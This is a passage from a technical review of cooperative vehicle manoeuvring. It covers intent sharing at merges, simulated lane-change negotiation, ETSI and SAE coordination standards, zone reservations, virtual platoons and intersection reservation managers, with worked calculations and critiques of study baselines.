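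Wang and colleagues prove that the ego vehicle can compare two times instead of checking every possible motion of the other car. T₁ is the earliest time the other car could reach the conflict zone. To find it, the ego vehicle assumes that the car accelerates at its announced upper bound until the announcement expires and at its physical maximum after that, within the speed limits that apply in each period. T₀ is the time at which the ego vehicle has cleared the zone. The calculation of T₀ uses the strongest acceleration that passengers' preferences allow if the ego vehicle is automated, and the weakest that the driver normally uses if a human is driving.

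A situation belongs to the no-conflict set if and only if T₀ < T₁, a result proved in two theorems, one for automated and one for human-driven ego vehicles. The proof relies on the vehicles only moving forward. The remote car reaches the zone at T₁ in the worst case and no earlier under any other motion, so a merge that avoids a conflict in the worst case avoids one however the remote car moves. The ego vehicle therefore merges ahead if it clears the zone before the other car can arrive, and otherwise yields.

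The ego vehicle thus yields in the uncertain set as well as in the conflict set, even though many merges in the uncertain set would have avoided a conflict. An intent message can let it make those merges. The published theorems cover one approaching car, and *Multi-Vehicle Conflict Management With Status and Intent Sharing Under Time Delays* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to several vehicles and delayed messages.

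### A merge worked through

Let an automated ego vehicle stand on a ramp, 30 m before a conflict zone 20 m long. The vehicle is 5 m long, so its front has to travel 55 m before its rear is clear. At 2 m/s² from rest, this takes

T₀ = √(2 × 55 / 2) ≈ 7.4 s

On the main road, another car is 120 m from the zone and travelling at 13.4 m/s (48 km/h). The ego vehicle assumes that the car could accelerate at 3 m/s² up to 20 m/s. Reaching that speed would take the car 2.2 s and 36.7 m, and it would cover the remaining 83.3 m at 20 m/s:

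T₁ = 2.2 + 83.3 / 20 ≈ 6.4 s

Since 7.4 s is more than 6.4 s, the ego vehicle has to yield. If it went anyway and the other car accelerated, the ego vehicle's front would be only about 10 m into the zone when the other car arrived.

Now the other car announces that it will not exceed 13.8 m/s for the next 10 seconds. Even if it drove at that speed from the start, it would need 120 / 13.8 ≈ 8.7 s to cover the 120 m. The ego vehicle clears the zone more than a second earlier, so it can go. By then the ego vehicle is doing almost 15 m/s, so the car behind will not close in on it while the announcement holds.

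| What the ego vehicle has received | Fastest the other car might go | Earliest arrival | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its own sensor data | 20 m/s | 6.4 s | Yield |
| Another vehicle's detection of the car | 20 m/s | 6.4 s | Yield |
| The car's announced speed limit | 13.8 m/s | 8.7 s | Merge ahead |

The shared detection in the middle row does not help here because it gives a distance of 120 m and a speed of 13.4 m/s, which the ego vehicle has already measured. A more accurate detection would change the result by a few hundredths of a second, because the uncertainty is in how the car will accelerate. If the car had been hidden, the ego vehicle would have needed the detection, but it would still have had to yield after receiving it.

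The announcement has to cover enough time. If it covered only 3 seconds, the ego vehicle would have to assume that the car might accelerate afterwards, and the car's earliest possible arrival would fall to 7.25 s, which is slightly too early. The benefit also depends on the ego vehicle's driver. A person whose gentlest normal merge is 1.4 m/s² needs up to 8.9 s to clear the zone, so an assistant following the rule would advise that person to wait despite the announcement.

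This calculation uses only the upper bound on the sender's speed. The sender can still brake for a pedestrian, because arriving later does not interfere with a merge ahead of it. A commitment not to speed up for a few seconds is therefore much easier to make and keep than a commitment to an exact trajectory. An ego vehicle merging behind the sender instead needs assurance that the sender will not linger in the zone, which is harder to give.

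The ego vehicle could have merged without the message by predicting that the other car would hold its speed and arrive after 9.0 s. That forecast would usually be right, since few drivers accelerate hard towards a merging car, but it offers no protection when one does. How much an announcement helps therefore depends on how cautious the ego vehicle would be without it. A planner that allows for every physically possible motion gains many usable gaps, while one that already trusts its forecasts gains few but avoids some of the cases in which the forecast is wrong.

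### The Mcity merge experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the rule with two human-driven cars at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The ego car stood 30 m before a 20 m conflict zone, and each run began when the remote car was 150 m from the zone on the main road, travelling at about 13.4 m/s. The remote car broadcast its position and speed ten times a second in standard status messages, and once a second it broadcast its intent for the next 10 seconds. It drove one lane further over than a real merge would require, so that a conflict could not cause a crash.

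A computer in the ego car compared T₀ and T₁ each time a status message arrived. When T₀ was no longer smaller, the computer beeped and displayed a warning against merging ahead. The team had set T₀ by recording the ego car's driver merging several times and taking the slowest behaviour. In the first set of runs, the ego car stayed where it was, and the team measured how long the computer took to issue a warning. A later warning leaves the driver more time to take the gap. The team recalculated the results without the intent messages to get the figures for status messages alone.

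| Remote car's behaviour | Warning with status only | Warning with status and intent |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control at 30 mph | 2.7 s | 3.4 s |
| Driver slowing down from 30 mph | 2.8 s | 5.0 s |

With status messages alone, the warning came at almost the same moment whether the remote car held its speed or was going to slow down, because the two approaches looked alike at first. With intent messages, the two cases could be distinguished, and the ego driver had 0.7 s more time when the remote car held its speed and 2.2 s more when it was going to slow down.

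The size of these gains depends on what the computer assumes about the remote car when it receives no intent messages. *Experimental Validation of Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering*, an earlier conference paper by the same group (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues), used the same layout and obtained warning times under cruise control of 3.3 s with intent messages and 2.6 s without. It lists a top speed of 15 m/s for the remote car, barely above the car's actual speed. Both warning times fit a slowest merge of about 7.6 s under that assumption. If the computer had allowed for 20 m/s instead, the status-only warning would have come after about 0.3 s, and the gain from intent would have been some 3 s instead of 0.7 s. The more cautious assumption makes intent look more useful, so the team did not choose the setting most favourable to it.

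In a second set of runs, the driver actually merged, starting at various times before or after the warning. Every merge ahead of the remote car that began before the warning ended without a conflict. Some that began shortly after the warning also succeeded, because the driver accelerated faster than the slowest recorded behaviour, and in one of these runs the warning switched off halfway through. Slightly later starts had mixed results, and the latest starts always led to a conflict unless the driver merged behind the remote car.

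This is good evidence that the rule works as the theorems predict, and with ordinary radios. It is weaker evidence of how the rule would perform in traffic. There were only two vehicles, and neither drove itself. The team derived the remote car's bounds from repeated runs of the same manoeuvre, which is more predictable than a driver on an unfamiliar road. Almost every message arrived on the small track, but reception worsened with distance in the team's tests on public highways.

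Wang and colleagues report that intent messages improved both safety and efficiency, but the rule without them was already safe because it allowed for everything the remote car could do. Their 2023 paper shows that even a single status message can be enough for an automated vehicle to prevent a conflict. The intent messages at Mcity added time in which the driver could still go.

### Lane changes in simulated motorway traffic

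The evidence for larger numbers of vehicles comes from simulation. In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) simulated a 5 km motorway with three lanes in each direction and traffic of 80% cars and 20% trucks. Avedisov and Altintas, of Toyota's InfoTech Labs, worked on both this study and the Mcity one, so the two do not come from independent groups.

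In the simulation, when changing lanes would benefit a car within 5 seconds but a vehicle in the next lane is in the way, the car checks whether the change would work if that vehicle braked at 2 m/s² for one second and then held its speed. If so, it uses a negotiation protocol based on SAE's standard to ask the vehicle to do this. An attempt fails if the lane change takes too long or the car gives up because traffic did not develop as it expected. The other vehicle may then have slowed down for nothing, but failure does not mean a crash.

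The study compared two ways for a car to predict the surrounding traffic before making a request. The baseline assumed that the nearest vehicles would keep their current speed. Assuming constant acceleration gave similar results. With intent sharing, the car had almost exact information about how the vehicles around it would move, including all those up to 500 m ahead.

| Vehicles per km and lane | Prediction | Successes per vehicle and hour | Failures per vehicle and hour | Reported success share |
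|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Constant speed | 4.1 | 3.1 | 57% |
| 15 | Intent sharing | 4.4 | 0.7 | 85% |
| 25 | Constant speed | 5.1 | 5.2 | 41% |
| 25 | Intent sharing | 6.2 | 1.6 | 79% |

Most of the improvement came from avoiding attempts that would have failed. Successful lane changes rose by only 7% in the lighter traffic and 22% in the denser traffic, while failures fell by more than two-thirds in both. The reported 41% success rate does not match the reported counts, since 5.1 successes and 5.2 failures give about 50%. With a stationary vehicle in the right-hand lane, which forced others to move over much as the end of an on-ramp does, success rates rose from 55% to 85% in the lighter traffic and from 47% to 79% in the denser traffic. The advantage in dense traffic is therefore probably closer to 30 percentage points than to 38.

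The baseline is weak because it assumes constant speed, which is about the simplest forecast possible. Vehicles often brake and change lanes on a motorway full of trucks and cars with different preferred speeds.

The intent condition, however, was close to ideal. The simulated vehicles did broadcast intent messages, but the deciding car relied on trajectories that the software generated by running the simulator's own driver models forward for all vehicles within 500 m. These trajectories were closer to what the vehicles would actually do than real broadcast plans would be, because a real car's plan rests on its own forecast of the traffic ahead and may be wrong by the time it arrives. Even so, 15% to 21% of attempts failed, mainly because of traffic changes beyond the 500 m limit.

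The simulation computes the other vehicles' trajectories from the right driver models, as a perfect predictor would. Very good forecasting could therefore have supplied the same information, apart from details such as each driver's preferred speed, which an observer would have to infer. The simulation shows how valuable accurate knowledge of others' movements is for coordinating lane changes, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge could come only from a broadcast.

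### How far learned prediction could close the gap

The Mcity and motorway studies compared intent sharing with baselines at opposite extremes. The Mcity baseline allowed for anything the other car could physically do, while the motorway baseline assumed that car would change nothing. Neither study included modern prediction software, which falls between these extremes because it learns from recorded traffic which movements are likely.

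Mozaffari, Sormoli and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory Prediction with Observations of Variable-Length for Motion Planning in Highway Merging*, give an idea of how much broadcasting planned trajectories could help. They trained a neural network on drone recordings of German motorway entries and exits. It predicts each car's likely path, with an estimate of uncertainty, from the car's movements, its distance to up to ten surrounding vehicles and the types of lane beside it. The network can start forecasting after watching a car for 0.4 s, whereas earlier learned predictors needed two seconds or more. However long it watched, its errors were smaller than those of a constant-speed forecast. When the team gave the network's forecasts to a merging car's planner, the car merged in dense traffic more safely, smoothly and efficiently than it did with constant-speed forecasts.

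Some of the 28 to 38 points in the motorway simulation would thus disappear against a better baseline. For example, a learned predictor would predict that a car closing in on a slow truck is about to brake or change lanes, while a constant-speed forecast doesn't account for either until it happens.

A predictor cannot always recover a driver's plan from the car's past motion. In the first seconds at Mcity, the car on cruise control and the car whose driver was about to slow down had nearly the same position and speed. A predictor that sees the same history in both cases has to give the same forecast for both. It might give a 30% chance that the car slows down, which may be an excellent estimate over many cars, but the ego vehicle still has to decide how to respond to this one. An announced bound removes that uncertainty for this car, provided that the sender keeps to it.

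Vehicles could also pool their forecasts. *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026) proposes that each vehicle broadcast its predictions of how others will move and merge the predictions it receives with its own. This helps when a hidden car or a detection error has spoiled one vehicle's forecast. Still, the pooled forecasts are all observers' guesses about other vehicles, and the reported gains in success were under 2%.

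Comparing a learned predictor with plans from real planning software, including plans the software later revised, could settle how much intent messages add. If the predictor did nearly as well, the case for broadcasting would rest on the rarer encounters in which a car's past motion gives no hint of what it does next, and on cautious planners that require a bound on the car's motion rather than probabilities.

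### The optional path field in European messages

European standards already allow a car to broadcast its predicted path. The second release of the cooperative awareness message, which vehicles send between one and ten times a second, has an optional container for this path. The latest version of the specification, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026), recommends including it at intervals of 950 milliseconds, which is close to the one message per second at Mcity. A receiver built for the first release can still read the rest of the message.

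The container can hold one or more paths. According to ETSI's data dictionary, a path becomes a trajectory when the sender attaches travel times, and it comes with a level of confidence in the prediction. This suits human-driven cars, which can only predict their path, but the merge rule needs a bound on how early the car can arrive. Suppose a car sends a trajectory that reaches the conflict zone in 8.9 s, with 80% confidence. The ego vehicle needs 7.4 s, but it has no bound on how early the car might arrive in the other 20% of cases. It would have to fall back on physical limits, and under those limits it had to yield.

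Molina-Masegosa and colleagues note that intent is optional in SAE's manoeuvre message too, and they want future standards to give it a larger role. While intent is optional, receivers must be able to operate without it.

Even if the field were compulsory, the sender would still choose its own plan. Mahajan and Zhang assigned their simulated sender its intent at random and did not settle how a car should choose an intent that serves both vehicles. On the ramp in the worked example, the ego vehicle could go because the other car happened to plan a steady speed. If the other car had planned to accelerate to 20 m/s, the ego vehicle would have learned sooner from the broadcast that it had to wait, but it could not have asked the other car to hold back for one more second.

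## The case for negotiating an agreed manoeuvre

Suppose the main-road car in the worked merge plans to accelerate to 20 m/s. It will arrive after 6.4 s, a second too early for the ego vehicle to go first. If it held its 13.4 m/s for five seconds before accelerating, it would arrive after 8.0 s, and the ego vehicle would clear the zone in time. A broadcast plan does not produce this delay, because the ego vehicle has no right to the gap and the other car has no reason to hold back unless it learns that another vehicle would use the extra time.

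Researchers who favour negotiation argue that many good merges need another vehicle to give something up, so the ego vehicle has to ask and get an answer before relying on that vehicle's cooperation. In *A Survey on Cooperative Architectures and Maneuvers for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Häfner, Bajpai and colleagues define a cooperative manoeuvre as one that involves at least two vehicles and requires at least one of them to change its behaviour. Exchanging information alone does not count.

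The other car loses about 1.7 s by holding back. If no cars follow it, the ego vehicle gains little more than that, because it could have merged behind the car two or three seconds later. If five more cars follow at two-second intervals, the ego vehicle saves over ten seconds, but each of the six cars may have to drop back by 1.7 s, a total of about ten seconds. The net saving is then small unless a larger gap further back absorbs the delay. Whether a concession is worthwhile therefore depends on the traffic behind the car that makes it and on how much each party minds waiting, and the vehicles have to find this out when they negotiate.

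### Planned and desired trajectories

Early protocols each handled one kind of manoeuvre, such as a lane change or a merge. *A Generic Approach towards Maneuver Coordination for Automated Vehicles* (Lehmann, Günther and Wolf, 2018) proposed a scheme that works for any kind, which Maksimovski and colleagues call the first generic protocol. *Method and device for the decentralized coordination of driving maneuvers* (Buburuzan, Engel and colleagues, 2019), a US patent held by Audi and Volkswagen, describes the same idea and includes Lehmann and Günther among its inventors.

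Every vehicle regularly broadcasts its planned trajectory and can add a desired one, which it could drive only if a vehicle with right of way made room. On the ramp, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The ego vehicle broadcasts a planned trajectory in which it stays put, and a desired trajectory in which it sets off at once and clears the zone after 7.4 s.
2. Every vehicle that receives the message checks whether the desired trajectory crosses its own plan. Only the car on the main road finds that it does.
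3. If that car is willing to help, it computes a new plan in which it holds its speed for five seconds, and broadcasts it.
4. The ego vehicle sees that the new plan no longer overlaps its desired trajectory, which now becomes its planned trajectory, and it sets off.

The scheme is implicit because the vehicles never send a message that explicitly accepts or refuses. If the main-road car's plan stays the same, the ego vehicle takes this as a refusal and keeps waiting.

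ETSI adopted the idea in its 2024 study, under the names reference trajectory and requested trajectory, and added rules for conflicts. Planned trajectories must never conflict. If two do, the vehicle with lower priority has to change its plan, and the other may change its own if the change is acceptable. If the conflict persists, both must fall back on a safe response, typically slowing down. This can happen when two manufacturers define a safe distance differently. For example, an entering car might accept a time to collision of under one second, while the car on the motorway requires a longer one.

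Requesting a manoeuvre is therefore safe, because until the other car adapts, the ego vehicle follows a plan that doesn't require cooperation. If the negotiation fails, both vehicles follow the traffic rules as they would have without it.

The implicit answer can mislead, however. The main-road car might slow down to let a pedestrian cross, then speed up again. Its new plan would look like consent, although the car had never evaluated the request. ETSI's extended version avoids this by numbering each trajectory, so that a vehicle can accept or decline a particular one. Häfner and colleagues see the advantage of explicit protocols as the certainty, when negotiation ends, that every party has agreed to the same manoeuvre.

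#### Putting a cost on a favour

In the basic scheme, the main-road car receives no information about how much the merge matters to the ego vehicle. ETSI's extended version adds a cooperation cost between −1 and 1 to each trajectory. A vehicle assigns −1 to the trajectory it would choose if all other vehicles made way for it, and 1 to the one that takes the greatest effort it would make for another vehicle. If the cost of its current plan is above zero, the vehicle needs help, and if it is below zero, the vehicle is willing to help others.

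Maksimovski and colleagues illustrate the exchange with a lane change, following a 2019 proposal by Llatser and colleagues. Car A's plan has a cost of 0.7, so it needs help, and car B's plan has a cost of −0.2, for a total of 0.5. B offers two alternative trajectories that would make room, at costs of 0.3 and 0.5. A replies with two requests, at costs of −1.0 and −0.8, and B picks the combination with the lowest total. Every combination improves on the original plans, with totals between −0.7 and −0.3.

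These sums are valid only if a cost of 0.3 means the same thing for every car. ETSI acknowledges that it doesn't, because each manufacturer calculates costs in its own way, and describes the values as indicating a trend. The formula also doesn't prevent a manufacturer from exaggerating how badly its cars need to merge.

Costs are most useful when several cars compete for the same space. In one of ETSI's examples, an accident has closed the right-hand lane. A car in that lane must either change lanes before reaching the accident or stop, while a second car wants to enter the same gap from another lane. The first car's plan and request differ greatly in cost, so the car opening the gap accepts that request and declines the other. In ETSI's overtaking example, where two cars have an equal claim to a gap, the first to request it gets it.

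#### The radio load

Trajectories take up more of the radio channel than the 51-byte intent messages at Mcity. In a separate study of message timing by Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, each trajectory covers 10 seconds with 30 points. A message takes 329 bytes with only the planned trajectory and 608 bytes with a second trajectory as well. At the ten messages a second assumed in the earlier schemes, the 240 vehicles on a kilometre of dense six-lane motorway would generate 6.3 Mbps with the smaller messages, more than the 6 Mbps at which the simulated radios transmit.

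The study therefore tests two rules for sending messages less often. One raises the message rate when a vehicle's plan brings it level with a neighbour within three seconds. The other sends a new message when the plan differs by more than 1.5 m from the last plan broadcast, a threshold small enough to capture any lane change. Under both rules, vehicles send requests and answers without waiting for the next regular message. Both rules supported coordination with less load on the channel, but the standard mechanisms that limit transmissions on a busy channel could significantly disturb that coordination.

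### One exchange under the SAE protocol

SAE standard J3186 defines a manoeuvre sharing and coordinating service that uses explicit messages. The vehicle that sends the request is the host vehicle, and the one that replies is the remote vehicle. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues implemented the service for lane changes in their 2025 motorway simulation, in which one ego vehicle always negotiates with one other car. The timings below come from that implementation.

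1. **Awareness.** The ego vehicle follows the traffic around it until it finds a lane change worth asking for.
2. **Request.** The ego vehicle broadcasts a request every 100 milliseconds until the other car responds, for at most one second. The other car therefore has about ten chances to receive it.
3. **Response.** The other car checks the request against its own situation and replies.
4. **Confirmation.** The ego vehicle acknowledges the agreement and confirms that it is carrying out the manoeuvre. It repeats this message every 100 milliseconds.
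5. **Execution.** The other car brakes briefly to open a gap, and the ego vehicle changes lane when the gap is large enough. Confirmations stop when the lane change is complete or the time limit has passed. The limit is the ego vehicle's first estimate of the completion time plus three seconds.

The one-second limit on the negotiation matches a target that Häfner and colleagues proposed because traffic may not change too much in that time. Executing the manoeuvre takes longer. One second of braking at 2 m/s², as in the simulation, makes the other car only 2 m/s slower, so the gap has grown by 9 m five seconds after braking starts. Traffic can change a lot in those seconds, which is why most failures in the simulation occurred during execution.

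| What goes wrong | Ego vehicle | Other car |
|---|---|---|
| No response within one second, because messages were lost or the other car is already cooperating with someone else | Cancels the negotiation and keeps its planned trajectory | Continues as before |
| The other car declines | Keeps its planned trajectory and yields where the rules require it | Continues as before |
| Traffic changes and the ego vehicle has to change its manoeuvre | Abandons the lane change | Has slowed down for nothing and can resume its own plan |
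| The time limit passes | Abandons the lane change | The same |

In the second row, the ego vehicle's fallback is the one ETSI gives for a rejected request, which is to apply the traffic regulations.

Agreement is harder among three or more vehicles, because some may receive a message that others miss. Maksimovski and colleagues describe a protocol that Xu and colleagues (2019) designed for this case. The ego vehicle sends a request, and each car whose plan conflicts with it replies with a promise listing the alternative trajectories it could drive. The ego vehicle combines these into one collision-free plan for all the vehicles and sends it in a confirmation. It starts the manoeuvre only after new broadcasts show that the others have adopted the plan.

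If a request or promise is lost, no car has changed its driving yet. The confirmation is the critical message, because one car may receive it while another does not. If car B receives it and car C does not, B slows down, C carries on, and the ego vehicle waits for a time limit to pass before aborting. B loses some time but is no less safe, since cars may promise only collision-free trajectories. The protocol also forbids a car from sending a different promise or confirmation for a certain period, so that the participants cannot follow contradictory plans.

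### Reserving the conflict zone

A planned trajectory contains more information than the other car needs. The car on the main road needs to know when the ego vehicle will occupy the conflict zone, but not how it accelerates on the ramp. Heß, Lattarulo and colleagues (2018) designed a protocol in which vehicles negotiate that occupancy directly by reserving a stretch of road for a time window.

According to Maksimovski and colleagues, a request contains the start position and length of the reserved stretch, the time interval, a speed, the sender's identity and a reference number. The ego vehicle on the ramp would request the 20 m conflict zone from 5.5 s, when its front would enter, to 7.4 s, when its rear would leave. The car on the main road, due after 6.4 s, checks whether it can plan a collision-free trajectory that stays out of the zone during that interval. It sends a commit message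 if it can and rejects the request if it can't.

A car that agrees to keep out of a reserved space can choose how to do so. It can hold its speed for five seconds, brake a little or change lanes, and it can switch between these options. Under a trajectory agreement, a similar change would require a new message and perhaps another round of negotiation. Reservations also need little radio capacity, because vehicles send them only when they need cooperation, as an addition to the standard status message.

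The disadvantage of exchanging only reservations is that vehicles get no information about each other's plans until one of them makes a request. In the trajectory scheme, the ego vehicle can determine in advance which cars are in its way and whether one of them is about to turn off. With reservations alone, it has to predict this from its own sensor data.

Heß and colleagues combined the protocol with a planner that treats movement along the lane and movement across it as separate problems. Each can be solved as a convex quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem for which fast, reliable methods exist. The planner can therefore compute several options in each update cycle, such as staying in the lane or merging into a reserved gap, and pick the best. This helps in a negotiation because another car's offer is worth accepting only if it is better than what the ego vehicle could do alone.

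A vehicle also needs protection against an agreement that turns out to be unsafe. *Safe Cooperation of Automated Vehicles* (2017) describes a supervisor module that sits between the software that decides on manoeuvres and the low-level controller. At fixed intervals, the supervisor looks for a proof that the next requested movement is safe. If it finds one, it passes the movement on. Otherwise it substitutes an emergency action that it has already proved safe. The vehicles can then negotiate however they like, since a bad agreement leads to an emergency action and not directly to a collision.

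### Virtual platoons

In a platoon, vehicles drive close behind one another in one lane, and each adjusts its speed to the one ahead. A virtual platoon applies the same idea to vehicles on different approaches. Each car works out its distance to the conflict zone, and the cars order themselves by that distance as if they were in a single lane, so a car from the south can follow one from the west. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues credit Englund and colleagues with proposing virtual platoons to organise how vehicles cross an intersection.

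Suppose two cars approach a crossing at 50 km/h, one 70 m from the conflict zone and the other 80 m. In the virtual lane, the second car is 10 m behind the first, measured from front to front. If the zone is 10 m long and each car is 5 m long, the first car's front must be 15 m past the start of the zone before the second may enter. A one-second margin adds 14 m, so the second car has to drop back from 10 m to 29 m behind the first in the 5 s before the first reaches the zone. It can brake at 2 m/s² for 2.5 s and then hold its lower speed, about 32 km/h. Neither car stops, and the second can speed up again once the first has passed.

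The method gives the cars a single order and one following rule, so they don't have to arrange separately each time one gives way to another. When a third car arrives, it joins the end of the virtual lane and follows the second, with no need to renegotiate. The method also builds on existing technology for following a car ahead, although here the follower usually can't see that car and depends on the radio for its position and speed.

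The vehicles must still agree on the order. Distance to the zone is an obvious rule, but two cars at equal distances need a tie-break, and a bus or an ambulance may need a place further forward. Disturbances also spread further than on a normal road. If the first car brakes for a pedestrian, every car behind it in the virtual lane has to react, including cars on approaches where the pedestrian is not in the way. A car without a radio has no place in the line unless another vehicle or a roadside sensor reports it.

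Häfner, Bajpai and colleagues criticise research on cooperative intersections for concentrating on controlling the vehicles. Many of these studies do not propose a communication protocol, and most assume that reception is perfect and every vehicle cooperates. Virtual platoons are most convincing under these assumptions, because each position in the line depends on the one before it.

### The SAE and ETSI standards

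Cars from different manufacturers can negotiate only if they use the same messages and rules. The United States has a published standard for this, SAE J3186. Its first edition, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service*, appeared on 23 March 2023 and defines use cases, protocols, system requirements and message sets for cooperation between vehicles. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists that edition as current.

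J3186 divides a manoeuvre into one or more sub-manoeuvres. Each specifies the vehicle that will carry it out, the vehicles it affects, its timing and speeds, and the space it needs, which the standard calls the target road resource. According to ETSI, a sender can describe this space as a box at a given position, a box bounded by one or two surrounding vehicles, or a trajectory. A sender can therefore use the standard to make either Lehmann's kind of request or something close to a reservation. A box between two vehicles suits a motorway merge well because the ego vehicle's target gap moves with the traffic.

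Europe is further behind. ETSI's 2024 study offers a draft message format as an initial contribution. In January 2026, *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026) still described the specification itself, TS 103 561, as ongoing. Meanwhile, research groups had been designing their own formats. *AutoMCM* (2021), for example, collected the requirements from earlier work and proposed a message that met them all.

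ETSI's draft covers more than SAE's first edition, since roadside units and central systems can also propose manoeuvres. It encodes a trajectory by reference to lanes, as a distance along the lane and an offset from its centre, over a horizon of about 30 seconds. This makes lane changes explicit in the message and reduces the effect of small errors in the sender's position. However, both vehicles need a map of the lanes, and the receiver has to match the sender's description to its own map. If the match is wrong, the planned trajectory appears in the wrong lane.

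Several questions remain open in the European work. Vehicles regularly change the identity in their messages to prevent tracking, but a change during a manoeuvre could stop the other car from recognising its partner. ETSI suggests letting vehicles keep one identity until the manoeuvre ends. It also asks how to ensure that two vehicles supporting the same use case carry it out in the same way. Both organisations also still have to harmonise the European format with J3186.

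### Effects on traffic

In the 2025 motorway simulation, each vehicle completed a coordinated lane change about every 10 to 15 minutes on the road without an obstacle. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that these manoeuvres improve traffic flow, but in their own results they report the number of manoeuvres, not travel times.

A rough calculation shows how much time agreed lane changes might save. A car that wants to drive at 120 km/h loses a third of a second for every second it is stuck behind a truck at 80 km/h. If each agreed lane change freed the car ten seconds earlier, six in an hour of driving would save it 20 seconds, or about half a percent. The cars that made room would lose some time, offsetting part of this gain. The gain could be larger if the agreements prevented hard braking that would have spread backwards through the traffic, and smaller if making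 room caused such braking.

In the runs with a stationary vehicle on the road, there were more attempts at coordination than without it at 15 vehicles per kilometre per lane, because cars in the blocked lane requested to move over. At 25 vehicles, there were fewer. Traffic had bunched up around the obstacle, so the ego vehicle often did not send a request because another car could not have made room without braking too hard. Pairwise requests thus had the least scope in dense traffic at a bottleneck, where drivers would most want help, because there was little space between vehicles to redistribute.

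When vehicles had each other's plans, most successful lane changes took place almost exactly when the ego vehicle had planned them, while with constant-speed forecasts they often came earlier or later. The car that makes room also benefits, because the plan shows how long it will have to hold back.

The simulated cars were also unusually cooperative. In the study of message timing, every car accepted every request, and in the 2025 simulation very few negotiations failed. Neither study shows how often a car would agree if its passengers were in a hurry or its manufacturer had set it to refuse most requests. The benefit on real roads depends on how often cars agree.

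Simulations in which a roadside computer does the planning show much larger gains. In *Performance Evaluation of Cooperative Driving Automation Services Enabled by Edge Roadside Units*, Jung and Mun (2026) use SAE's manoeuvre messages to send guidance to the vehicles. They report average speeds at intersections and roundabouts up to 192% higher than under a policy that lets vehicles through one at a time, in order of arrival. Because of that baseline, the figure is weak evidence of what two cars can achieve by negotiating.

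Research with real vehicles has mainly tested whether the messages and software work. ETSI describes message formats from a French, a German and a European project that all tested manoeuvre coordination, but it does not report effects on traffic. *Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Prioritization of Public Transport and Emergency Vehicles* (2026) implements the implicit scheme so that ordinary vehicles can make way for buses and ambulances. A trial with two or three equipped cars can show that a request gets an answer in time and that the gap opens, but it cannot measure traffic flow, which depends on how the delay spreads to dozens of vehicles behind.

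Simulations can include those vehicles, but the 2025 simulation kept negotiations from interfering with each other by barring vehicles from starting one within 500 m of another still under way. On a motorway, this leaves room for many separate lane changes. At a busy crossing, all the cars that need to agree are within 500 m, so only one pair could negotiate at a time. Without the rule, a car could receive several requests at once, and granting one might make another impossible. ETSI notes that agreement among more than two vehicles can take several rounds of proposals and counter-proposals, although it may also lead to the best trajectories for everyone involved.

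## The case for a coordinator that sets the crossing order

If five cars approach a crossing on each of two roads, 25 pairs could meet in the conflict zone, and an agreement between one pair can upset the plans of several other cars. A coordinator replaces these separate agreements with one timetable. Advocates treat the conflict zone as a single shared resource. *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems* (Tachet, Santi and colleagues, 2016) compares the conflict zone to an airport, where aircraft receive time slots.

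One argument for a coordinator is that it can break deadlocks. If four cars are each waiting for the one on their right, their requests still reach the coordinator one after another, so it can grant the earliest. Advocates also argue that a coordinator can find crossing orders that cars negotiating in pairs would miss, because it can add up the delay to every car at the junction.

### Reserving tiles in space and time

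Many later designs build on the one that Dresner and Stone (2008) describe in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*. Their vehicles drive themselves, and a computer at each junction accepts or rejects reservations for space and time inside it, much as a hotel handles bookings. The procedure is as follows:

1. **Request.** An approaching car estimates when and at what speed it will reach the junction. It sends these two values along with its turning direction, its size, and its acceleration and braking limits.
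2. **Screening.** The coordinator rejects the request at once if the car has asked again too soon after a refusal. It also rejects a car that seems to be behind another in the same lane whose request has just failed. It estimates each car's distance by multiplying the arrival speed by the time left until arrival.
3. **Simulated passage.** The coordinator divides the junction into a square grid of tiles and moves a virtual copy of the car across it in small time steps. At each step it notes which tiles the car and a safety margin would cover. It first assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can to its top speed. If that fails, it tries a constant speed, but only for cars that arrive faster than 10 m/s.
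4. **Grant or refusal.** If no other car has reserved any of those tiles for the same moments, the coordinator reserves them and sends a confirmation. This gives the start time, the lanes for entering and leaving, and the acceleration the car must follow. Otherwise it sends a refusal.
5. **Fallback.** A refused car slows down and asks again, usually after half a second or less. It may not enter without a reservation, so if necessary it stops at the line. A car that has a reservation but cannot arrive on time cancels it and makes a new request.

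Dresner and Stone call this policy first come, first served, because a car that has reserved a tile keeps it even if another car requests it later. Several cars can still be inside the junction at once, because cars on separate paths use different tiles and cars on crossing paths can use the same tile a moment apart. The coordinator enforces a full following interval only on the tiles at the edge, so that two cars leaving in the same lane don't end up too close together.

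A central scheduler can still deadlock. In the first version, cars had to hold a constant speed inside the junction, so a car that had slowed down while waiting for a reservation crossed slowly and occupied its tiles for longer. This made the next car slow down even more, and in heavy traffic the junction eventually seized up. Letting cars accelerate as they crossed solved this. The screening rule in step 2 fixed another fault, in which cars further back in a lane held reservations that blocked the car at the front.

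### Delays against traffic lights and stop signs

Dresner and Stone measured delay as the extra travel time that the junction causes. Their prototype simulation had one lane in each direction, a speed limit of 25 m/s (90 km/h) and no turning cars. They compared reservations with traffic lights that changed on fixed cycles of 10, 30 or 50 s. At about one vehicle per second, traffic exceeded the capacity of all three lights and queues kept growing. Reservations on a grid of two by two tiles delayed each car by less than a tenth of a second at the same rate. When the whole junction was a single tile, which only one car could occupy at a time, reservations worked well up to about 0.65 vehicles per second, above which traffic jammed.

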